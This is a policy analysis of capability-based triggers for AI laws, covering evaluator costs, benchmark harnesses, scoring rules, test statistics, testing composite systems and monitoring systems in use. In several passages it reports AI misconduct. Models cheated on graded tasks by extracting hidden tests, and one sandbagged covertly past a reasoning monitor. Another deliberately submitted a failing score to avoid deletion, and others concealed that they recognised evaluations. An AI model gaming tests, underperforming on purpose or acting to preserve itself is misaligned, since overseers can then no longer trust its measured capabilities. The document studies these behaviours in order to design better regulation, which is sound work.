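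The table compares the three kinds of outside evaluator. The size thresholds for Anthropic's draft come from the company's June policy framework, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it.

| | FRONTIER Act verifier | Illinois auditor | Evaluator in Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
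| Government approval | Licence from Commerce | None | Registration with Commerce |
| What it judges | Whether safety practices are adequate | Whether the developer complied with the law's safety rules and its own framework | The developer's models and practices, for catastrophic risk |
| How often | At least every six months | Every year | Periodically |
| Imminent danger | Refer to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours | No specific duty | Report to Commerce within 72 hours |

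### What would testing cost a ten-person firm?

Neither the Illinois audit rules nor the FRONTIER Act's rules for verifiers set a price. An evaluator's main expenses are computing, building and maintaining the practice networks, and employing people who can adjust the system and interpret the results. If a product changes often, the evaluator may have to repeat much of this work.

Suppose each attempt by the flaw finder costs $50 in computing. Twenty attempts on each of ten networks would cost $10,000. If the evaluator also needed 30 days of staff time at $1,500 a day, that would add $45,000, for a total of $55,000. At these assumed prices, the firm would pay $660,000 a year if it updated its product every month and had to repeat the whole test each time. Automating the tests would reduce the staff time, and requiring new tests only after major changes would reduce the number of tests.

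A more demanding test could cost far more. An evaluator with the resources of the EU Code's model attacker, ten professionals and €1 million, would use 30 person-months of work in three months, which would occupy the ten-person firm's entire staff. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or an average of at least $3.3 billion a year. If a euro is worth roughly a dollar, the test would cost such a developer about 0.03% of a year's AI spending.

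The large developer can also spread the cost over everyone who uses its model, while the ten-person firm has one product and perhaps a few dozen customers. The small firm could raise its prices, but a competitor that stayed outside the rule would not have to. Some builders might leave the market or sell their products to a larger company. Others might avoid improvements that would require another test, including safety improvements.

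As drafted, the FRONTIER Act avoids these questions because the ten-person firm has trained no frontier model and so would have no duties under the bill. To cover dangerous systems built by small firms, legislators would have to give up that advantage and decide who pays for the tests.

The most promising arrangement for small builders is probably a cheap standard test that each firm runs itself, followed by an outside test only if the score is close to the threshold. A public body such as CAISI could design the standard test, and specialist contractors could do the outside tests. The government could pay for the outside tests in the fields where it most wanted to find dangerous systems. Some firms would run the first test badly or dishonestly, so evaluators would also need to check a random sample of low scores. This arrangement would cost much less than a full assessment of every product,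 but it would be a new public programme and would strain CAISI's current budget.

### When the test itself does harm

Testing a system for dangerous skills can itself cause harm. To find out whether a system can break into a network, an evaluator has to ask it to attack one, with the safeguards weak enough for it to succeed. If the practice network has an unexpected connection to the internet, the system may reach computers whose owners did not agree to the test.

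CNA reported in October 2026 that AI agents had escaped their developers' control and caused security incidents. Such incidents are much smaller than the catastrophes that frontier laws describe. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories had involved more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But a law that required many more companies to run cyber tests would create many more chances for a smaller accident, including at firms with little experience of isolating a dangerous system.

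The US House of Representatives bill would cover some accidents of this kind. A frontier developer would have to report a loss of control over its frontier model within 72 hours, and the definition makes no exception for tests. It does exempt a model that deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, which is sensible because evaluators are looking for such deception. But if the ten-person firm's product escaped during a test, the firm would not have to report it under the bill, because none of its models is a frontier model.

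It is less clear who would pay for damage caused by testing. The protection from lawsuits covers losses from a catastrophe, which the bill defines by the same casualty and damage thresholds as the state laws. If a verifier's test went wrong and shut down a hospital's computers, causing $10 million of damage but no injuries, the protection would apparently not apply and the hospital could sue. Such a claim might bankrupt a specialist subcontractor with ten employees, and insurance against it would add to the price of testing.

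Anthropic's draft may have an advantage here. Hashim, who is otherwise very critical of it, says its provisions on companies' security and on failures to contain a model are better than the FRONTIER Act's. A capability trigger for composite systems would need similar rules for evaluators. At a minimum, they should have to isolate the practice networks, watch the system while it runs, stop the test if it reaches anything outside, and tell the owners of any computers it has entered. Those precautions would make each test slower, more expensive, and harder for small builders to run on their own.

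## How stable are capability measurements?

A capability trigger needs a test that gives similar results when repeated. In 2026, evaluators got very different scores for the same models when they changed the software around the model or the scoring rules. Some tests also involved so few attempts that luck could explain much of the difference between two scores. The frontier laws don't set passing scores for capability tests, so most of the legal thresholds in these examples are hypothetical.

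### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's best scores, published on the same day, as 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

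| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a law set its threshold at 80%, Astra's legal status would depend on the harness at every level of effort. If the threshold were 50%, Astra would cross it at every level in the Provider Adapter harness but only at the top three in the Standard harness. These puzzles don't measure danger, but anyone who designs a test of network attacks also has to choose a harness and a level of effort.

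OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the history instead. OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies, and now publishes results from both setups.

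If capability measurements triggered legal duties, a developer that wanted to avoid them would have good reason to accept a harness that discards the model's reasoning.

Harnesses also matter when a law compares models, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities does. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses. Astra itself scored 62.7% with a different harness, so a regulator who made the same mistake could take a difference between harnesses for a large difference in capability between models.

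### The rules for marking

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure Sol's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it used its trial submissions to extract information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

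METR's estimate depends on how it counts those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If the legal threshold were 60 hours, Sol would fall below it under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and above it under either alternative rule. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. If so, an evaluator could change the result without changing the scoring rules.

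It isn't obvious which rule a law should use. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the test is meant to measure ordinary programming skill. But in a test of hacking skill, a system that gets its answer by breaking into the marking software has arguably shown the skill that worries legislators.

Refusals create a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. OpenAI treats 80%, the score of a consensus of experts, as an indicative threshold. Astra scored 63.33%, but many of its remaining responses were refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold.

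The raw score could badly understate what someone would get from the model after removing its safety training. The adjusted score is an upper limit, because Astra might have gotten some of the refused questions wrong. Evaluators could avoid much of the guesswork by testing a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol, apparently for a similar reason.

Marking rules matter much less when a score is far from the threshold. On a set of virology questions with a threshold of 31%, Astra scored 55.78% before the adjustment and 63.11% after it. Some corrections are also so small that they would change the legal status only of a model almost exactly at the threshold. Anthropic lowered one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on a web-research benchmark from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways.

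### The number of attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a practice corporate network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to carry it out. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

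Suppose a law covered any system that completed the attack at least half the time. The older version would be outside the law and the newer one inside it. But ten attempts give only a rough idea of a system's underlying success rate, p. The exact 95% interval shows how rough. For three successes in ten, its limits are the values of p that satisfy these two equations:

Lower limit: P(3 or more successes in 10) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.07

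Upper limit: P(3 or fewer successes in 10) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.65

The older version's interval is therefore about 7% to 65%. The same calculation for six successes gives about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap between 26% and 65%, and both include the legal threshold of 50%.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two systems are equally good. In a direct comparison using Fisher's exact test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time if they were. The newer version's 6 out of 10 on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence by itself that it is better. It probably is better, though, because it also completed a second practice network, "Cooling Tower", that the older version never finished.

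Chance can produce mistakes in both directions. A system with a true success rate of 30% would succeed five or more times in about 15% of ten-attempt tests, and the law would then wrongly cover it. A system with a true rate of 60% would succeed fewer than five times in about 17% of tests, and the law would then fail to cover it.

Evaluators can get more information from each attempt by counting completed steps. The older Mythos version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. But some steps matter more than others, and a trigger based on the average could cover a system that always stopped before doing any damage.

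Measured capability also depends on the token budget for each attempt. AISI stopped its network attacks at 100 million tokens, although Mythos was still making progress. In a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with that limit, and also solved the sixth every time without it. AISI keeps the limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes sense for comparing models over time, but a safety regulator would want to know what the model can do with a larger budget.

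### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested, and might behave differently as a result. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at extra-high effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at extra-high effort. Apollo was testing whether Astra would deceive or sabotage, and concluded that it could infer little from low rates of misbehaviour because of this awareness and the short testing period.

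A model may also recognise a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Evaluators who rely on what a model says may therefore conclude that test recognition is falling when it is rising.

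The main worry for a capability trigger is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. If the legal threshold were 75%, that drop would move Astra from above it to below it. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide the sandbagging, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, but the same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's.

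OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The experiment measured Astra's ability to sandbag when told to, and doesn't show that Astra held back in its real capability tests. But IAPS describes a case in which a model worked out all the right answers and submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though no one had told it to preserve itself. Repeating a test like that a hundred times would narrow the interval around the score, but the score would still be misleadingly low.

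### The effect outside the test

Legislators care about test scores because they want to know what people could do with a system. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), provides the best evidence of this for biology. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

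Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. These numbers were too small for the comparison to detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled results across all the tasks after the trial and estimated that the models made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

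If the legal threshold were a 1.5-fold increase in the chance of success, the best estimate would be slightly below it. But the interval runs from a sizeable decrease to more than a doubling, so the trial is too imprecise to show whether the models were above or below the threshold. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, which suggests that the models helped somewhat even where they didn't change the final result.

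The result also depended on which participants the researchers counted. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). If a law required a "statistically significant" effect, lawyers could dispute which participants to count.

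Trials like this are also too slow to decide the status of a new model. The participants finished in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. The models companies sell now may help more, but the trial doesn't measure how much more.

Cyber tests leave a similar gap. AISI's practice networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's release didn't lead to a catastrophe. That is some evidence against a direct link between scores and harm, though safeguards and luck could also explain the lack of a catastrophe.

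### When a company can't rule out a capability

AI companies have to classify their models before these doubts are settled, and they sometimes choose the stricter level as a precaution. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" in biology because three of four tests exceeded its indicative thresholds. It suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be useful, and says further laboratory studies could change its mind. On raw scores, at most two of the four would have exceeded their thresholds. OpenAI also tightened its security when it decided that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in cyber, and later concluded that the model had reached it.

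Similarly, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold for weapons.

Doubt about a model's capabilities doesn't always lead a developer to apply the stricter safety level. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on LessWrong, examines Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 rather than the next level up. On one task, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, exceeding the 100-fold threshold. According to the critique, Anthropic's decision about the model's autonomy rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff and their qualitative impressions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the release but thought the process behind it was breaking down.

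Companies also classify models by comparing them with each other. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research because Sonnet 5 did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. That reasoning works only if Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 correctly. METR likewise judged that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, although it trusted none of its own time-horizon figures. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

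These decisions may all be sensible, but the test scores didn't determine them. Someone had to decide how much doubt to accept and who should bear it. A law would have to specify both, and that choice could matter more than the score. If the threshold were 50%, three possible rules would lead to different outcomes for the two Mythos results from AISI's practice network.

| When the duties apply | 3 successes in 10 (interval 7–65%) | 6 successes in 10 (interval 26–88%) |
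|---|---|---|
| Only if the whole interval is above the line | No | No |
| If the score is at or above the line | No | Yes |
| Unless the whole interval is below the line | Yes | Yes |

The last rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it is hard to satisfy with a small test. A system that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31%. Ruling out a rate above 5% by the same method would take 72 failures in a row.

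A company can be as cautious as it likes with its own model, but if a government imposes duties backed by fines, the developer needs to know which of these rules applies. A "cannot rule out" standard with no stated level of confidence lets whoever makes the decision set the threshold.

### What would make the results more reliable?

If a legislature required everyone to use a fixed public harness, evaluators would all run the same test, and a firm could check its own product before release. But Astra scored 37 points lower in ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is fixed and public, than in the alternative. A fixed harness is also a poor fit for composite systems, because the builder's own scaffold is part of what needs testing.

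It would be better to standardise the practice networks, budget, number of attempts and marking rules, and let the builder connect its own scaffold. The networks should probably stay secret and change regularly, both to stop developers from training for them and to make the test harder for a model to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists memory of established benchmarks among the ways a model can recognise a test.

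Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance. If the two Mythos versions had succeeded in 30 and 60 of 100 attempts, their intervals would have been about 21–40% and 50–70%, which don't overlap. Even then, the newer version's lower limit would be just under the 50% line. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many runs, and so roughly four times as much computing. Extra runs don't correct for a weak harness, a bad marking rule or a model that is holding back.

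Legislators could also set the legal threshold below the level they consider dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety margins to allow for uncertainty in risk estimates. Suppose legislators worried about a 50% success rate but applied the law to any system that succeeded in at least four of ten attempts. A system with a true rate of 60% would then escape the law about 5% of the time, down from 17%. But a system with a true rate of 30% would be caught 35% of the time, up from 15%.

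A ten-point margin is also far too small to cover the difference between ARC Prize's two harnesses. METR's highest estimate for Sol is at least 24 times its lowest, and a margin wide enough to cover that range would bring in many harmless systems. Safety margins work best after the law has fixed the harness and the marking rules, leaving chance as the main source of error.

The law could also require developers to report their strongest result. This would stop a firm from testing its product in several harnesses and submitting the lowest score, but it would also penalize firms that test more. If the threshold were five successes in ten attempts, a system with a true success rate of 30% would have a 15% chance of reaching it in one batch and about a 96% chance of reaching it at least once in 20 batches. A careful firm could therefore reach the threshold by luck while a careless one with the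 same product stayed below it. To prevent this, firms should report every result and the number of attempts, and evaluators should rerun the test that produced the strongest result before that result has legal effect.

### Can a firm know its legal status in advance?

A developer can estimate compute before training, but it can't know then whether its model will score four out of ten on a set of practice networks. Opponents of capability triggers can therefore object that a developer would learn whether the law covered its model only after paying to train it.

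Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer compute as the main trigger partly for this reason. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs, so they need a measure that works before a model becomes dangerous. They also argue that capability tests can't detect dangers nobody has thought to test for. They would still use broad capability tests to decide when to change the compute threshold, with a substantial safety margin until the tests become more precise.

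Supporters of capability triggers can reply that compute counts are also estimates. Raman and colleagues point out that there is no standard method for measuring compute, and the disagreement over fine-tuning is one sign of that.

The reply is correct, but developers can manage errors in compute estimates more easily than errors in capability measurements. A developer that planned a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could use almost twice that much compute and still be below 10^26. It can also track the total during training and stop before reaching the threshold. Developers can't control capability this way, and METR's figures for Sol show how much larger the measurement error can be.

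The objection is weaker for firms that fall outside compute triggers. The ten-person firm doesn't train a model, so it has no training run to plan around. It needs to know its status before it sells the flaw finder, and by then it has a product it can test. Duties such as checking customers or reporting misuse don't have to begin any earlier.

However, the firm's status could change without the firm deciding anything. AISI notes that estimates of a model's capabilities can change meaningfully when a later version is released. If the flaw finder called a model through an online service, it might cross the legal threshold as soon as the supplier replaced that model with a stronger version.

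The law could give such a firm some certainty by tying its status to the tested version. If the firm ran the required test honestly and the result was below the threshold, it could treat the finder as exempt for, say, six months, unless it or a supplier made a major change. The firm would have to record which model versions it used, and its suppliers would have to tell it when they changed a model. Some dangerous systems would stay exempt until the next test, so whoever set the length of the exemption would be deciding how much of that risk to accept.

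## Can combinations built by third parties be tested?

Evaluators can test a finished product if its builder hands it over. It is much harder to test in advance everything that outsiders might assemble from existing models, because there are so many combinations. Suppose builders can choose from 20 models and 100 tools, such as code runners, search engines and network scanners, and that each system uses one, two or three of the models and exactly five of the tools. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, the counts are:

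Groups of models: C(20, 1) + C(20, 2) + C(20, 3) = 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350

Sets of tools: C(100, 5) = 75,287,520

Combinations: 1,350 × 75,287,520 ≈ 10^11

That makes about 100 billion systems before anyone chooses a scaffold. An evaluator who finished one test every second would need more than 3,000 years to test them all. Builders also have far more than 20 models to choose from. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a count of more than 900,000 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, though many seem to be modified versions of others.

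### Why most combinations don't need a test

The problem is smaller than the count suggests. Tools such as a currency converter or a restaurant guide don't help a system break into a network, and a weak model adds little to a strong one. Suppose evaluators know that only eight of the 100 tools are useful for network attacks and only four of the 20 models are strong enough to matter. The table shows how quickly the number of combinations falls and what the tests would cost at $55,000 each, the price assumed earlier for testing the ten-person firm's flaw finder.

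| What evaluators test | Combinations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three of 20 models, with five of 100 tools | About 100 billion | $5.6 quadrillion |
| Up to three of 20 models, with five of the eight useful tools | 75,600 | $4.2 billion |
| Up to three of the four strong models, with five of the eight useful tools | 784 | $43 million |
| Up to three of the four strong models, with all eight useful tools | 14 | $770,000 |

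The last row assumes that extra tools never make a system worse. That may be wrong, since a model can waste its attempts on tools it doesn't need.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. They found that nearly all depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. This gives some support to their suggestion that evaluators could concentrate on a few models. But the index covers popular general-purpose products and leaves out agents built for a single field, so it would not include the flaw finder. Someone planning an attack might also choose quite different parts.

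The reduction from 100 billion tests to 14 also depends on knowing which models and tools are strong. Testing models individually helps, but the tenth-ranked model may have the one skill that the top four lack. In AISLE's experiments, the model that gave the best answer on the OpenBSD flaw misjudged harmless code that three others got right.

Random sampling wouldn't solve this problem. If 1,000 of the 100 billion combinations were dangerous, 10,000 random tests would have about a one in 10,000 chance of finding any of them. Evaluators have to look where they expect danger, so they are likely to miss a combination that nobody thought of.

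### Reference scaffolds

A regulator could maintain a reference set of strong scaffolds and run every new model in each of them. The set might include a coding agent, a program that makes many attempts and keeps the best, and a scaffold that divides work among several models. With ten scaffolds, testing 20 models one at a time would take 200 tests, and each new model would add ten. Testing a new model both alone and in every group with one or two of the existing 20 would take 2,110 tests, so evaluators would have to choose which groups were worth trying.

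Evaluators could start with existing open-source scaffolds. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents they examined had an open-source framework or harness, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Someone would have to keep the set of scaffolds up to date and adapt each one to each model.

This method fails when a private scaffold is better than anything in the set. A regulator would probably include something like Semgrep's general-purpose coding scaffold, which missed the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE says it found that flaw using cheap models and its own scaffold. If so, the regulator could badly underestimate such models.

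A high score in a reference scaffold is good evidence that a model can be dangerous, because anyone with a similar scaffold could get the same result, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### A margin for later improvements

Regulators could allow for better scaffolds by assuming that builders will get more out of a model than evaluators did, but they would have to decide how much more. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Davidson and others examined the gains from tool use, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among several answers and generating better training data. Like the estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, the study expressed each gain as an equivalent increase in training compute. Most of the gains were more than fivefold, and many were more than 20-fold.

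A compute threshold is easy to adjust for a gain of this kind. Dividing the American threshold of 10^26 by 20 gives 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is half the European threshold. Two of the flaw finder's three models would then exceed the threshold, as would Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek R1 on the rough estimates given earlier. But the duties would fall on the models' developers, most of whose customers are doing nothing dangerous, and the ten-person firm would still have no duties.

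A margin is harder to set for a capability test, because a gain in compute can't be converted directly into a number of practice networks. Each of the finder's models breaks into at most one of the ten networks, while the finished product breaks into six. To catch the product by testing its parts, a regulator would have to lower the threshold from five networks to one, which any model with a little hacking skill might reach.

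It is also unclear how gains combine. Two techniques that each have a gain of 5 could have a combined gain of 25 if they corrected different weaknesses, or barely more than 5 if they corrected the same one. Davidson and others measured performance on benchmarks, using techniques available by 2023. Their figures show that a margin might need to be large, but a regulator can't use them to work out how much a scaffold built in 2026 adds to a model's ability to break into networks.

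### Retesting after a change

A law could require a new test when a system changes, instead of relying on predictions of how it will improve. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would license private verifiers, has a rule of this kind. The US House text defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new way to fine-tune the model, releasing its parameters and "adding a new feature". Before or when it deploys the modified model, the developer would have to publish a report that included any risk assessment it had made under its safety framework and the results.

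Because the definition mentions new features, a developer that let its model run code or call other models might have to report on the change even if it had done no further training. However, the definition is partly circular, because a change counts only if it makes an assessment necessary, and the developer may not know that until it has done some testing. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write more precise criteria, which would largely determine which changes count.

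The bigger limitation is that the duty applies only to the company that trained the frontier model. If the ten-person firm connected a frontier model to a code runner, probably nobody would have to publish a report, because the firm would not be a frontier developer and the model's developer would not have changed how it deployed the model.

The bill's emergency powers could affect outside builders more directly. If deploying a frontier model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict that deployment for particular people, purposes or means of access. The Secretary could therefore order a developer to stop supplying its model to one firm, which might disable that firm's product. But someone would first have to discover the danger, and the power wouldn't help with a system built entirely from smaller models.

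Any retesting rule also needs a way to ignore trivial changes. Suppose a product used three models, each updated four times a year, and 20 tools, each updated monthly. A full test after each of those 252 changes would cost about $13.9 million a year at $55,000 a test. A sensible rule might require a full test only when the builder replaced a model, raised the limit on attempts or gave the system access to something new, with a cheap automated check after other changes. The builder should compare each version with the last fully tested one, since many small changes can add up to a large one.

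### A duty on the builder

A law could also require builders to test the systems they assemble. Williams and colleagues call anyone who modifies another company's foundation model a "downstream developer", and they count adding a scaffold as a modification. One option they discuss is requiring these developers to test for new dangerous capabilities and report risks and incidents. Evaluators would then have to consider only the products that exist rather than all 100 billion possible ones.

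There are still many products to test. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. One $55,000 test for each of 18,000 organisations would cost $990 million. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest criteria for limiting any duties to some downstream developers, ideally those likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level.

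Builders may also know too little about their components to test them well. A firm that uses a model through an online service can't see how the developer trained it and usually can't switch off its refusals. The developer could provide a version that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did for METR, but it would have to trust thousands of small firms with that version.

Williams and colleagues prefer to start with voluntary guidance rather than a general duty on builders. They also want any rules for foundation model developers to cover the risks from later modifications, which might mean requiring a developer to limit what customers can change. They would add targeted duties for builders who could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. In March 2025, they noted that verifiable examples of downstream developers causing harm were "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a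 modification caused the harm.

This order makes sense when a regulated company supplies the main model. It makes less sense for the flaw finder, because the developers of its models have no duty to limit what the firm does. For such systems, a targeted duty on the builder is probably the only one of these options that would get the finished product tested.

Voluntary disclosure has produced little evidence so far. By the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues had found agent-specific safety documents, known as system cards, for only four of the 30 agents in their index: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 agents they found no information about testing by outsiders.

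These figures describe what companies publish, and some may test their agents privately. But Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four companies offered substantive comments. Nine of the 30 agents had published capability benchmark scores, so developers seem somewhat more willing to publish evidence that an agent is useful than that it is safe.

American states may want to impose such a duty even if Congress doesn't. The FRONTIER Act's July text would stop them from placing new duties on AI developers for transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk, but they could still regulate how "deployers or users" use AI systems. The ten-person firm might count as only a deployer of other companies' models. But the US House text gives "artificial intelligence model" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence", and a developer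 includes anyone who builds one. A court might therefore decide that the firm was a developer because it had built the finder, and that the state rule was invalid. Representative Trahan's summary of the revised bill suggests that it would leave the states more room to regulate.

### Monitoring systems in use

A regulator that can't test a combination before release may be able to watch what it does afterwards. Much of the necessary technology already exists at the companies that run models for customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) used documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to examine 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems while they run, and found that 15 already had some commercial technology behind them.

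These companies can count the tokens in each request, including those a model uses for private reasoning. They can link requests to a customer's account, filter outputs, limit how fast a customer sends requests, and suspend the account. Some also keep the content. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, though approved customers can opt out. Google's cloud service keeps logs of prompts and responses for 60 days for certain models, including Claude Mythos, regardless of what the model's developer does.

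A provider could use these records to notice an account that was scanning hundreds of networks. But if the flaw finder used one company's model to read code, another's to write attacks and a third's to check the results, each company would have a record of only its part of the work. The companies would have to share information about their customers to reconstruct all of it.

Ansari also rated how well each of the 20 methods works against people who try to get around it. The table shows how many methods he considered adequate against a user of an AI service and how many against a deployer, the organisation that runs the system.

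| Resources of the person or organisation | Adequate against a user | Adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The ratings are Ansari's judgments, not the results of experiments. A second person checked seven of his ratings of how ready the methods were and agreed exactly on five. The lower numbers in the deployer column are still justified, because most of the methods work at the provider's platform, and a deployer with enough skill and hardware can run an open-weight model without that platform. Such a deployer can switch off the filters, ignore the limits, keep no logs, and retrain the model to remove safeguards built into its parameters.

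Ansari concludes that an open-weight model running on a private machine has "no shared monitoring substrate at all", so he falls back on governing the chips. That would be difficult for small models, because many run on ordinary computers. Puri notes that MacBook chips are widely available without export restrictions and can run many advanced models. He also argues that closing the accounts of people who misuse online models makes offline models more attractive to them. Provider monitoring may therefore work best against careless users, while the people who most want to avoid it move to private hardware.

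Incident reports don't depend on how a system runs, because a victim can report an attack without access to the attacker's computer. The FRONTIER Act would let both developers and members of the public report critical safety incidents. The Under Secretary would have to review the developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's. Neither an attack by a product built from smaller models nor an accident while testing one would count as an incident.

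Victims may not know what attacked them, either. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents identify themselves to websites in a stable way that the sites can check, and six send requests that look like those of an ordinary Chrome browser. An incident report would be more useful if investigators could also require the builder to name the models, tools and scaffold involved. Evaluators could then test that combination and others like it. This would be a much better use of their time than sampling from 100 billion combinations, but the tests would come only after harm had happened.

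### Systems that users assemble

In many products, the customer chooses the components. Thirteen of the 30 agents in the index are business platforms where customers build their own automated workflows. Nine of the 30 explicitly let users choose models from different providers, and 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. A platform with these features has no fixed list of components for an evaluator to test.

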